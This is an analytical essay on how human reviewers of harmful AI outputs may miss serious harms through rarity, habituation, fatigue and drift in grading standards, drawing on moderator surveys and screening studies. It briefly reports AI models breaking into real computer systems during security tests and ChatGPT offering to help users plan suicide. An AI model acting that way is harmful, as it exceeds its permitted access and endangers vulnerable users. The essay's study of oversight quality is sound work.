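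Subsequent search misses, in which a reviewer finds one target and overlooks another, should be more common after automated grading, because most of the forwarded transcripts already contain something to find. If the software highlights the passage it scored as harmful, the highlight might act as the first find and draw attention away from the rest of the transcript.

The largest change is in how often each reviewer sees serious harms. At the same reading speed, a reviewer sees as many in an hour of the filtered queue as in five 40-hour weeks of the raw one. Even if they spend twice as long on each output, they see six an hour. The team reads slightly fewer serious harms in total, but a full-time reviewer sees them far more often. If habituation or comparison with recent outputs lowers grades, it should do so in the filtered queue. Automation may therefore reduce misses caused by rarity but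 increase those caused by exposure.

A first pass also creates misses that no reviewer can prevent. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first stage flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Serious cases were still extremely rare among the flagged transcripts, so a first pass doesn't always produce a queue like the one in the example.

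### Telling these effects apart from habituation

Reviewers should miss a larger share of serious harms in the raw queue if rarity is the main problem, and in the filtered queue if exposure is. Comparing two real queues wouldn't show which is the main problem, because the software changes which harms reach people as well as how many. A researcher could instead put the same serious outputs into four queues, making them either rare or common and mixing them with either harmless outputs or disturbing ones that aren't serious. Rarity should increase misses whatever the other outputs are like, while habituation to harmful material should increase them mainly in the disturbing queues.

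Another test would have reviewers also look for something harmless, such as outputs that recommend a particular fictional hotel, matched to the serious harms for rarity and difficulty. Suppose that over a month reviewers went from missing 15% of both to missing 30% of both. Desensitization would be an unlikely explanation, because spotting a hotel recommendation doesn't depend on an emotional reaction. If they still missed 15% of the hotel recommendations but 30% of the serious harms, desensitization would be more plausible, but so would the possibility that they were grading each output against a more extreme set of recent ones. Reviewers would need a reason to care about the hotel recommendations, or they might stop looking for them.

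The timing of misses would also help tell these effects apart. A vigilance decrement should build up during a session and shrink after a break. The low-prevalence effect should persist after a night's sleep if serious harms are still rare, and should weaken once they become common. Long-term habituation should appear at the start of a shift and increase over months of exposure, even if prevalence stays the same.

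Review software could record most of the data needed to distinguish habituation from incomplete reading, including how long each output was open and how far the reviewer scrolled. If a reviewer spent four seconds on a 2,000-word transcript and missed the harm at the end, the short reading time is enough to explain the miss. If they spent eight minutes on it and graded the harm "moderate", habituation is still a possible explanation.

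## What red-teamers and content moderators report, and what their gradings show

Researchers have asked red-teamers and content moderators how the work makes them feel much more often than they have tested how well they do it. No known study links a red-teamer's accuracy to the amount of harmful output they have read or their time in the job. Most of the direct evidence comes from interviews and surveys about distress, which can show whether the work changes people but not whether those changes lead them to miss harms.

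### Interviews with red-teamers

For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. All of them did moderation, data labelling or red-teaming, which the researchers call content work. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed were red-teamers. Most of these red-teamers also moderated content or labelled data, so it is hard to tell which part of the job affected them.

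The nine red-teamers worked with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, about an hour and a half at a stretch, while 61% of the sample did so for 30 to 40 hours a week. The outside experts who tested GPT-4 spent at most 40 hours on it in total, which someone working 15 hours a week would pass in the third week. Red-teaming was barely an established occupation in 2023, so full-time red-teamers may now read much more harmful content.

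Symptoms were mild on average across the whole sample. Participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and said they rarely had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. Those who spent more hours a week on the content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), and so did those who worked longer without a break from it (0.43). These correlations account for about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep. Long hours can disturb sleep in any job, so the content may explain only part of these correlations.

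Some people were much worse off than average. One could no longer watch films or listen to podcasts that involved severe violence or danger to children. Others went over their past decisions outside working hours and felt guilty about them.

Zhang and colleagues found that red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output. One red-teamer studied white supremacist blogs to learn how people wrote there, then used that language at work. Another found a prepared list of prompts reassuring because they hadn't invented the prompts themselves.

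Zhang and colleagues describe this as moral injury, the distress people feel when they do or witness something that violates their values. When they later presented their findings to 14 content workers in workshops, moral injury was among the problems participants were least inclined to recognise. Only one participant identified as an AI tester, though, so moral injury may be a bigger problem for people who elicit harmful material than for those who only read it.

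Guilt might also make a red-teamer stop before finding the worst thing the model will do. A prepared list of prompts might ease the guilt, but it limits the search to attacks someone has already thought of.

### The argument from other professions

Pendse and colleagues compare four parts of red-teaming with other occupations to look for protective practices that red teams could adopt.

| Part of red-teaming | Comparable occupation |
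|---|---|
| Playing a malicious person | Actors |
| Coming to terms with one's own part in a possible harm | Mental health professionals |
| Documenting the harm | Conflict photographers |
| Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Content moderators |

Red-teamers may find their work stressful even though they know they are talking to a machine and nobody is getting hurt. As evidence, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, by Slater and colleagues. Participants had to give a virtual woman electric shocks of increasing voltage when she made mistakes in a memory test. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text, which is closer to red-teaming a chatbot.

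This is decent evidence that knowing a scene is fictional doesn't prevent a stress reaction, but much weaker evidence of lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues support the claim of lasting harm partly with studies of veterans, in which those who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers adjusted for their exposure to violence. Unlike red-teamers who persuade a model to describe a killing, though, these veterans had killed real people.

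The four comparisons also differ in how useful they are for predicting missed harms. Only moderators spend their days sorting large volumes of material by how harmful it is, whereas an actor who plays a murderer, for example, doesn't have to grade the murder for severity. Researchers have surveyed moderators several times.

### Surveys of moderators

Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 188 moderators for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* and found that 34.6% had moderate to severe distress on a ten-question test called the CORE-10. Pendse and colleagues mistakenly report this share as 93.1%, a figure that also includes moderators with low or mild distress. The remaining 6.9% scored in the healthy range.

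In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) repeated the survey with 160 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry.

| CORE-10 range | First survey (188 moderators) | 2025 survey (160 moderators) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Low to mild | 58.5% | 51.3% |
| Moderate to severe | 34.6% | 24.4% |

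The first survey recruited people through social media and professional networks, and moderators upset by the job may have been more likely to respond. The second reached about 80% of the company's moderators, so its results should represent that workforce better. They may not apply elsewhere, because working conditions and content vary so much. For comparison, Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored in the moderate-to-severe range.

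In both surveys, moderators who reported seeing distressing content every day had more symptoms of distress and secondary trauma than those who rarely saw it. In the second survey, the daily group scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than the others on a 40-point scale.

That pattern is hard to use as evidence about desensitization, because a desensitized moderator might not count a violent video as distressing. Suppose two moderators watch the same 50 violent videos a day. One still finds them upsetting and reports daily exposure to distressing content, while the other has stopped reacting and reports exposure less than once a month. The survey would show that the moderator with more exposure is more distressed, even though both saw the same videos. The first survey's definition of distressing content, anything the average person might find upsetting, was meant to avoid this problem.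 But a moderator who has seen thousands of violent videos may no longer be a good judge of what upsets the average person.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used more specific psychiatric measures in *I've Seen Enough*. They surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors, mainly in South Asia, and had trained evaluators interview a separate group of 45 people in the US. The US group included moderators and, for comparison, data labellers and technical support workers. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and over 40% scored above the cut-off for probable depression.

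The interviewers also rated the US moderators' post-traumatic symptoms as more severe than the comparison group's by 1.5 standard deviations, which is a very large difference, but the number of people was small. The moderators were about twice as likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives. This could include episodes from before they took the job, so some of the difference may have existed already.

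The research is thin. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) describes only a few very recent studies that tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, with little agreement on what to measure. None of the surveys described here compared respondents' distress with the accuracy of their decisions.

### Separating content from conditions

Some of the distress has little to do with horrible content. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, point to quotas and to the constant measurement of accuracy, which moderators say can be just as stressful. In Zhang's interviews, one red-teamer worried about how the team would keep up with a growing volume of content, and another said their team was "always overbooked". A red-teamer might also lie awake worrying about what future AI systems will do, even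 if nothing they read at work upsets them.

In the first Spence survey, moderators who had supportive colleagues and were told their work mattered were less distressed. Those who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed. When the researchers accounted for these three factors, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that a good working environment protects people from the effects of the content.

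That conclusion goes further than the analysis supports. The moderators who saw the worst content may also have had the worst employers, and a one-time survey can't separate the two effects. Showing that support protects people would require evidence that distress rises less with exposure among moderators who have support than among those who don't. Gauthier and colleagues also found more depression among moderators who thought less of their workplace culture, but they claim only that the amount of exposure is not the only thing that determines the risk.

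Spence and DeMarco also found less distress among moderators who tackled problems directly, for example by planning what to do, and more among those who relied on denial or other kinds of avoidance. Their paper contradicts itself about coping that aims to manage emotions, linking it to lower distress in one place and higher distress in another. Gauthier and colleagues similarly found that avoidant coping predicted more severe symptoms, including three months later.

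Avoidance could affect grading because a reviewer who dreads a certain kind of output may skim it and miss a serious harm near the end. The short reading time would look like haste or boredom, even though the reviewer still found the material too upsetting to read closely. Neither study tested whether avoidant moderators read less carefully.

These causes should produce different errors. Work pressure should make a reviewer worse at everything, including spotting the harmless hotel recommendations in the test from the previous section. Avoidance should cause more misses in the material the reviewer dreads. Long-term habituation should lower grades even when the reviewer has plenty of time and reads every word.

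### Hardened, on edge or both

Content moderators say that they become desensitized. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, a 2023 qualitative study by Spence and colleagues, they also reported cynicism, detachment, intrusive thoughts and disturbed sleep. They disagree about whether desensitization helps or harms their work.

Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed considered resilience a requirement of the job. Someone who is too upset to finish reading an output can't grade it properly, so a weaker reaction could improve detection. Decety similarly suggests that physicians control their own distress to help the patient.

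The most direct testimony supporting the habituation theory comes from another of Zhang's interviewees, who had become hardened to harmful content through frequent exposure and thought this could cloud their judgment. But this is one person's impression, and people have trouble noticing their own misses. A reviewer who grades a serious harm as moderate usually has no reason to think about it again.

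Zhang and colleagues report that other workers described the opposite change, with exposure making them more sensitive and hypervigilant in daily life. If hypervigilance carries over into grading, it should lower a reviewer's criterion for flagging an output, so that the reviewer catches more serious harms but also raises more false alarms. It might not affect their work if it consists of avoiding crime dramas or worrying about their children.

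One interviewee felt both hardened and hypersensitive. This is consistent with the dual-process theory of habituation, in which habituation and sensitization develop separately. People may also react less to the material they see at work and more to everything else.

When some members of a team harden and others become hypervigilant, the team's average can hide both changes. Suppose every reviewer on a team starts out like the one in the first section, with a d-prime of 2 and a neutral criterion, and then half become stricter by 0.5 about what counts as serious and half become more lenient by 0.5.

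| Reviewers | Serious outputs caught | Other outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 84% | 16% |
| Hardened half | 69% | 7% |
| Hypervigilant half | 93% | 31% |
| Whole team afterwards | 81% | 19% |

The team's hit rate falls by only three percentage points, but a hardened reviewer now has a 31% chance of missing a serious harm, compared with 7% for a hypervigilant one. Someone who looked only at the team's totals might conclude that its members had become slightly worse at recognising serious harm, when none of them had. A red team therefore needs to track hits and false alarms for each reviewer.

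How much desensitization affects grading depends on the grading rules. Gillespie and colleagues describe the main approach to moderation in the earliest days of social media as "Feel bad? Take it down". Under that rule, a desensitized moderator who no longer felt bad would leave harmful posts up. A written scheme with definitions and examples gives reviewers criteria other than their feelings. But Gillespie and colleagues say that red-teamers have had to invent their own categories of harm. A team whose scheme is vague may still rely on gut feelings.

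### People who read users' chats

Journalists have reported on people outside red-teaming who read disturbing material for AI companies. The best-known early report, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), describes outsourced workers in Kenya who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information.

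OpenAI also has a small team that reviews conversations when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, and the team can ban accounts, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the few people who had to search through millions of messages couldn't keep up with the disturbing content.

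The volume of messages alone could explain many missed harms in that situation. At 60 messages an hour and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need more than eight years to read a million messages. Even a reviewer whose reactions had not weakened would miss nearly all the harmful messages, because they would never open them.

Other harms went unnoticed because nobody was looking for them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when ChatGPT offered to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A company that judged its reviewers by how many harmful chats became public could easily mistake a gap in their instructions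 for a lack of vigilance.

Reading users' chats also makes different emotional demands from red-teaming. The reader is dealing with real people and may later learn that one of them died, whereas red-teamers usually know that they or a colleague provoked the output. The reports about OpenAI are therefore more useful as examples of how organisations miss harms than as evidence of how exposure affects red-teamers.

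### Self-grading and well-being in early red-teaming

The best-known early data come from Anthropic's project with crowdworkers, which Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022. Gillespie and colleagues report that Anthropic told untrained workers to "make the AI behave badly", then had the same workers judge how harmful the answers were. Anthropic also measured the workers' well-being, and Pendse and colleagues report that the workers felt positively about the task, unlike the red-teamers in Zhang's interviews and in some press accounts.

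Exposure may explain the difference. The crowdworkers in that project averaged about 120 conversations each with the model, and some of the answers must have been harmless. People who elicit harmful output for 15 hours a week, year after year, see far more of it. The crowdworkers' good mood also isn't evidence of how well they graded, just as Zhang's interviewees could feel terrible and still grade accurately.

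Self-grading also makes habituation harder to study. A worker may exaggerate the harm out of pride at breaking through the model's safeguards, or underrate it after reading 20 similar drafts. If a worker's grades fell over time, the cause could be habituation, boredom with the task or less severe answers from the model.

### Agreement between reviewers

Teams often judge the quality of grading by how often reviewers agree about the same outputs, but this can be misleading when serious harms are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 outputs. Each flags 20 as serious, and they agree on 10 of those. They also agree that 970 outputs are not serious, so their overall agreement is 98%, even though each reviewer flags only half of the outputs that the other flags as serious.

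Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both reviewers flagged outputs at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In this example p_o is 0.98 and p_e is 0.961, so kappa is only about 0.49, even though the reviewers agree on 98% of outputs.

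Kappa can still fail to show a decline that both reviewers share. Suppose that a year later both need stronger grounds to flag an output, and each flags 10 of another 1,000 similar outputs, including five that both flag.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged by each reviewer | 20 | 10 |
| Outputs flagged by both | 10 | 5 |
| Overall agreement | 98% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.49 |

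The team now flags half as many serious harms, while one measure of quality has improved and the other hasn't changed. If exposure affects everyone in a similar way, we would expect their standards to drift together like this. The company might even welcome the falling numbers as proof that its model had become safer. Having people regrade some of the first year's outputs would help to settle whether the team's standards or the model had changed.

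Disagreement between reviewers doesn't necessarily mean that one of them has made a mistake. Gillespie and colleagues say that social media companies that first relied on their own employees often underestimated the harms faced by women and by racial and sexual minorities. A new reviewer who grades racist outputs as more severe than the veterans do may be less desensitized, or may know more about what the words mean. Zhang's interviewees valued diverse teams for this reason, but one warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group could have long-term effects.

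### Order effects and drift in grading records

Review software already records who graded each output and when. In principle, a team could use these records to separate an order effect, where the previous few outputs influence a grade, from drift, where a reviewer's standard changes over weeks or months. A simple model would be

G = S + L + bP + hE

where G is the grade, S is the output's severity and L is the reviewer's usual leniency or strictness. P is the average severity of the last few outputs, and E is the total number of harmful outputs the reviewer has read so far. If b is negative, severe outputs lower the grades of those that follow, as range-frequency theory predicts. If h is negative, grades fall with accumulated exposure.

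Suppose grades run from 1 to 5, b is −0.2, and h is −0.1 for every 1,000 harmful outputs. After a run of outputs two grades more severe than usual, the next grade would fall by 0.4 on average. Accumulated exposure would take 4,000 harmful outputs to produce the same fall. Reordering the queue could reverse the first effect within minutes but wouldn't affect the second.

To estimate b and h, a team needs outputs that several reviewers have graded. Otherwise, it can't tell a lenient reviewer from one who received a mild batch. Managers often make this harder by sending the most difficult cases to the most experienced people. The team also needs reviewers who started at different times, because if everyone had started on the same day, h would include the effect of every change to the guidelines since then.

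An automated grader may not be a stable standard for measuring people. One of Zhang's interviewees used a model to identify sexual terms, ran the same prompt four times, and wondered how to reconcile the answers if each run gave a different result. Changes to the grader's model during the year also make its gradings drift.

A negative h might mean that veterans had stopped recognising serious harms, or that they had learned to stop overrating moderate ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent way of establishing which outputs deserved the top grade.

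Moderation companies probably have much of the necessary data. According to the first Spence survey, moderators may handle up to a thousand items a shift and have to classify more than 95% correctly. When serious harms are rare, a moderator could meet that target without using the top grade. But a company that kept the individual decisions could examine those on serious items separately and compare them with each moderator's history.

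Spence and DeMarco give some reasons why such work tends to stay private. Publishing it could help competitors, attract bad publicity or expose the company to legal claims. The company in their study didn't want its data shared. Researchers can still test professionals' judgments and publish the results, as they did in the experiment on TaskUs moderators and the illusory truth effect. However, that study concerned belief in headlines rather than the severity of harm.

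### Reviewers who leave

Departures can distort comparisons between new and experienced reviewers. In the first Spence survey, moderators who had done the job longer were neither more nor less distressed than the others. This could mean that the work has no cumulative effect, or that the people it affected most had already left. The researchers also suggest that the moderators who report desensitization may be those who stay in the job. Gauthier and colleagues required the international moderators to have at least three months' experience, which excluded anyone who had quit sooner.

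Departures can distort measures of accuracy in either direction. Imagine 100 recruits, 50 of whom find the work very distressing. In the first case, all 100 start by catching 84% of serious harms, and a year of exposure reduces this to 69% for only the distressed recruits. In the second case, exposure has no effect on accuracy, but the distressed recruits are more vigilant from the first day and catch 93%, while the others catch 69%.

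| | At the start | After a year, if everyone stays | After a year, if 40 of the 50 distressed recruits leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed recruits get worse | 84% | 77% | 82% |
| Nobody's accuracy changes | 81% | 81% | 73% |

In the first case, departures hide most of a real decline, so a manager who compared the 60 remaining veterans with new recruits would find a difference of only about two percentage points. In the second case, the same comparison would suggest that exposure had made people worse, although the team had only lost its most vigilant members. Losing them would still be a serious problem, but rotation would help only if it persuaded them to stay.

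Following the same reviewers from their first day would prevent the mistake in the second case, because each person's hit rate would stay level. It wouldn't fully solve the first, because the reviewers whose accuracy was falling fastest would still drop out. Their gradings from the weeks before they left would be especially valuable, but a study that analysed only those who completed the year would exclude them.

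## Rotation, breaks and exposure limits

Managers can try to protect reviewers' judgment by changing how long they work without a break, what they read, or how many months they stay in the job. People call several of these changes "rotation", but they address different causes of missed harms.

| Design | What it might counter | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks within a shift | Tiredness, lapses and short-term habituation | Reviewers return to the same queue with the same extreme examples in mind |
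| Alternating harmful and neutral queues | Short-term habituation, and comparison with a run of extreme outputs | Serious harms become rarer, so reviewers may stop expecting them |
| Moving between harm types | Habituation to one kind of material, and looking only for familiar harms | Habituation may spread to the new material, which the reviewer also knows less about |
| Fixed terms in the role | Long-term habituation, accumulated distress and slow drift in standards | The damage may happen long before the term ends |

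Breaks have the best evidence, most of it from airports and breast screening.

### Breaks at airports

European Union rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes at a time looking at X-ray images of cabin baggage, and then require at least ten minutes away from the images, according to *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA. Staff can do other work during those ten minutes, such as searching bags by hand, so the rule often leads to rotation instead of rest.

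Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested this schedule in a simulation in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, and Buser (2023) gives the details in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Seventy-one professional screeners took part. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other screened for 60 minutes without a break. Everyone did the test twice, several weeks apart, once with prohibited items in one-eighth of the bags and once with them in half the bags.

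Breaks made no detectable difference to hit rates or false alarms. Sensitivity didn't fall over the hour in either group, and rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. But the screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress afterwards.

People may try harder in a one-hour test than at work, so Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) ran a field study at an international airport, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. Over four months, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, or stop earlier if they felt tired. Another 19 kept to the 20-minute rule. Software added fictional threats to the X-rays of real bags so the researchers could count misses.

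The two groups found almost the same share of these threats, 85.5% with long sessions and 85.7% with short ones. However, the long sessions averaged only about 35 minutes, so the study is weaker evidence about a full hour than its design suggests. Screeners who could choose when to stop reported no more distress than the others.

Buser and colleagues found that hit rates did fall over a session when screeners worked fast. They describe a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez, who studied sessions of up to 30 minutes at another airport. When screeners there examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled.

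Differences between individual screeners mattered even more, explaining 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, pace and the other conditions in the researchers' model combined. A red team would therefore do well to check its quotas and each reviewer's hit rate before imposing a break every 20 minutes.

We can learn about tiredness and lapses from these studies, but very little about whether a break restores someone's reaction to descriptions of torture, because luggage isn't upsetting. In the earlier worked example of habituation, a 15-minute break restored only a small part of the response.

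### The mammogram trial

In English breast screening, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If both read a batch in the same order and their attention fades, they will be least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which one expert reads the batch in reverse order, so that at least one of the two should be fresh for each case.

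The trial covered about 1.2 million women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres, and a computer randomly chose the reading order for each batch. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The researchers had hoped that using opposite orders would help readers find five more cancers per 10,000 women. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from two fewer to four more, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

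Reversing the order probably failed because detection declined so little within a batch. The odds that a reader would detect a cancer were nearly the same for the fortieth case as for the first. Readers did become less willing to recall women for further tests, recalling 6.4% at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the fortieth case.

This trial tested case order and didn't change how much anyone read or how often they rested. A later analysis of the same data is more relevant to breaks. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked at experts who read up to 200 women's mammograms without a pause of 20 minutes or more. Over those 200 cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The cancer detection rate did not fall significantly. The researchers conclude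 that experts should be free to work in long sessions and choose their own breaks.

I think the English data are more compatible with a decline than this conclusion suggests. The best estimate was that the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five further cases, and the confidence interval included a fall of 0.6%. Over 100 cases, the best estimate compounds to a fall of about 4%, close to the statistically significant 5% decline that a Norwegian study of 610,104 women found. Over 200 cases, the English data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about a fifth.

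Readers in both countries raised far fewer false alarms as they went on, so the main change seems to have been a stricter criterion. Time away partly reversed it. When English readers started again after at least eight hours off, they recalled about 5% of women. The figure was 4.7% when the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes.

Making reviewers readier to flag outputs could help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how strict they had become. For a reviewer with a d-prime of 2, relaxing the criterion from 1 to 0.5 raises the hit rate from 50% to 69%. Relaxing it from −0.5 to −1 raises the hit rate only from 93% to 98%, and it raises the false alarm rate from 31% to 50%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English mammogram readers recall women so readily that they would miss few additional cancers if they used a somewhat stricter criterion. A red-teamer who escalates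 only the most blatant outputs may benefit much more from a pause.

### Changing what reviewers read

A neutral queue can correct grades that have slipped after a run of extreme outputs only if it includes outputs that the reviewer grades on the same scale. An hour of answering email gives the reviewer a rest, but no milder outputs to compare with the next threat.

Adding harmless outputs to the queue takes reviewers more time and lowers the prevalence of serious ones. In the earlier example of automated grading, 90 of the 450 outputs reviewers had to read were serious. Adding 450 harmless ones would halve the prevalence to one in ten and take another 7.5 hours at the same reading speed. A smaller number of mild and moderate outputs, spread through the queue, might correct the comparison with less extra reading and a smaller drop in prevalence.

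Moving people between harm types helps less the further habituation spreads. Let s be the share of habituation that carries over from the old material to the new. If a reviewer's response to the old material has fallen to R, their response to the new material when they move is

R_new = 1 − s(1 − R)

In the earlier invented example of long-term habituation, 60 working days reduced a reviewer's response at the start of a shift to 0.55. If only 20% of the habituation carries over to another harm type, moving the reviewer there raises the response to 0.91. If 90% carries over, as could easily happen in a move from violent threats to graphic abuse, the response rises only to about 0.60. The new material may also keep the reviewer's response to the old material from recovering.

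The film and pain experiments described earlier don't settle how large s is. A red team could get a rough estimate by having two groups of reviewers grade the same weapons outputs, one after a month of reviewing threats and the other after a month of neutral work. The groups would need similar experience and the same reference examples.

Rotation involves a trade-off, because material different enough to bring fresh reactions will often require different knowledge. A specialist in extremist slang who moves to malware may lose their old habituation but be unable to tell which outputs are dangerous.

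The direction of a move could also matter. Someone who moves from a queue of torture and child abuse to one of harassment may find most of the harassment mild by comparison and grade it too low for the first few days. Starting them on reference examples from the new queue would be a sensible precaution.

### Fixed terms for film classifiers

Members of Australia's Classification Board, which classifies films, computer games and some publications, can serve for at most seven years. According to Australian Classification's *Board appointments*, they may be reappointed within that limit, which also covers temporary members. Temporary appointments last from one day to three months, according to Australian Classification's *Classification Board*.

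The official explanation I can find for the cap concerns community representation, not the risk that years of violent films harden people. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee Inquiry* (2019) mentions the cap alongside the aim of a Board that broadly represents the Australian community. As Minister for Communications, Michelle Rowland likewise said that the Board must reflect the broader community to do its job.

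The need to represent the public is a good reason to replace reviewers when their task is to apply community standards. It is a weaker reason when they are judging whether a synthesis route for a nerve agent would work, because public opinion doesn't help much with a technical question.

Seven years is also much longer than the minutes or days within which psychologists have measured changes in judgment. A classifier who became habituated in their first three months could work for another 81 months under the cap. The cap could still limit a slower drift away from public opinion.

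Australia has had a way to check for that drift. The Australian Government describes panels of ordinary people who periodically classified material using the Board's methods, to see whether the Board's decisions matched community standards. This tests the Board as a whole, and a match wouldn't show that the cap was responsible. It would be more informative to compare each member's decisions with the panels' in that member's first and sixth years. A red team could similarly ask outsiders to regrade a sample of outputs, at least for harms that can be judged without specialist knowledge.

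### Limits for welfare and limits for accuracy

The airport rule exists to stop staff from missing weapons. British guidance on cervical screening likewise calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes so that screeners don't miss abnormal cells. The protections that AI companies describe for red-teamers, by contrast, are mostly meant to protect the workers themselves. Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI, in describing its external red-teaming, stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent because the work could cause psychological harm. They argue that employers must protect red-teamers from the hazards of the job, as factory owners must protect their workers. Their argument would hold even if distress did not affect red-teamers' grading.

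Whether a limit works depends on whether it is meant to improve detection or reduce distress. In the airport simulation, breaks reduced distress but did not improve detection. A company that had introduced them only to improve detection might have scrapped them and lost the reduction in distress.

The two aims can even conflict. Suppose a batch contains 100 disturbing outputs, and each causes distress proportional to the reviewer's response in the earlier worked example. One person who reads the whole batch has an average response of 0.66, for a total of 66 units of distress. If two people read 50 each, the average rises to 0.78, so each person bears only 39 units but the total rises to 78. Splitting the batch keeps reviewers more responsive, which under this assumption also means that each output upsets them more on average.

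Splitting the exposure between two people is better for welfare if serious symptoms appear mainly after very heavy exposure, because two people at 39 units are then safer than one at 66. If most of the harm comes from the first few hundred outputs, splitting the exposure harms more people.

Any daily limit should probably cover the number of harmful outputs as well as hours. In the earlier example, an hour of a filtered queue contained as many serious harms as five weeks of an unfiltered one. A two-hour limit that gave ample protection before the company introduced automated grading could allow far too much exposure afterwards.

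### Blurring and greyscaling

Employers can also make each item less intense without changing the schedule. Facebook lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale, although access to such tools varies between employers and some moderators say the tools make it harder to work accurately.

In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested greyscale and blurring on people recruited online, few of whom had moderated content before. In the first study, 309 people judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, against rules like Facebook's. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the original, grey or blurred images. They measured mood and anxiety before and after the task, then counted how often the images came back to mind uninvited during five minutes of reading about science.

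Neither method made a detectable difference to any of these. In a second study, 365 people chose which format to view. The originals were chosen by 70%, about half of whom said they wanted to judge the images accurately. Mood, anxiety and the number of unwanted memories were again similar across formats. People who chose a modified format found their unwanted memories more distressing, but this may be because more sensitive people chose it.

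Many of the people who used grey or blurred images believed that the change had softened the impact, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on reviewers' opinions of their own tools. Such beliefs may also explain some earlier, more favourable results. Lewitzka and colleagues describe a study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan in which professional moderators worked with ordinary images for two weeks and modified ones for the next two. Greyscale improved positive mood and blurring worsened it, but neither affected negative mood. The moderators knew that their images had changed, so they could have expected to feel better or worse.

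Control might be what helps. In an experiment by Das and colleagues, people who could adjust the blur on each image with a slider kept a more positive mood than those who saw everything unblurred. Participants in the 2026 study had much less control, because they made a single choice for the whole session. That study also covered only one short session, so its results can't rule out a benefit over months.

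The effect on accuracy is even less clear. Across both studies, people in every format correctly flagged at least 13.4 of 14 clear violations on average. But the researchers had chosen these images because almost everyone agreed about them, and they excluded anyone who got more than three wrong, so anyone badly misled by blurring would be missing from the results. The results also don't show how blurring affects accuracy on subtle cases, which are the ones a red team should worry about.

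The bigger obstacle for most red-teamers is that they read text, which they can't grade if it is blurred. A softened summary could leave out the step that makes a set of instructions dangerous. Removing near-identical outputs before anyone reads them would be safer, because it reduces exposure without hiding anything, as long as the software doesn't discard a version with a crucial difference.

### What turnover costs

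Shorter terms expose more people to harmful outputs. A team of 12 with five-year terms needs 12 people over five years, while the same team with one-year terms needs 60. Each of the 60 sees a fifth as much, but all of them have to learn the job.

Newcomers may also grade less consistently than the people they replace. Whether replacing a veteran is worthwhile depends on what has gone wrong with their judgment. The table uses made-up values for a recruit who is less skilled than an unimpaired veteran.

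| Reviewer | d′ | c | Serious outputs caught | Other outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recruit | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| Veteran whose criterion has become stricter | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| The same veteran after recalibration | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
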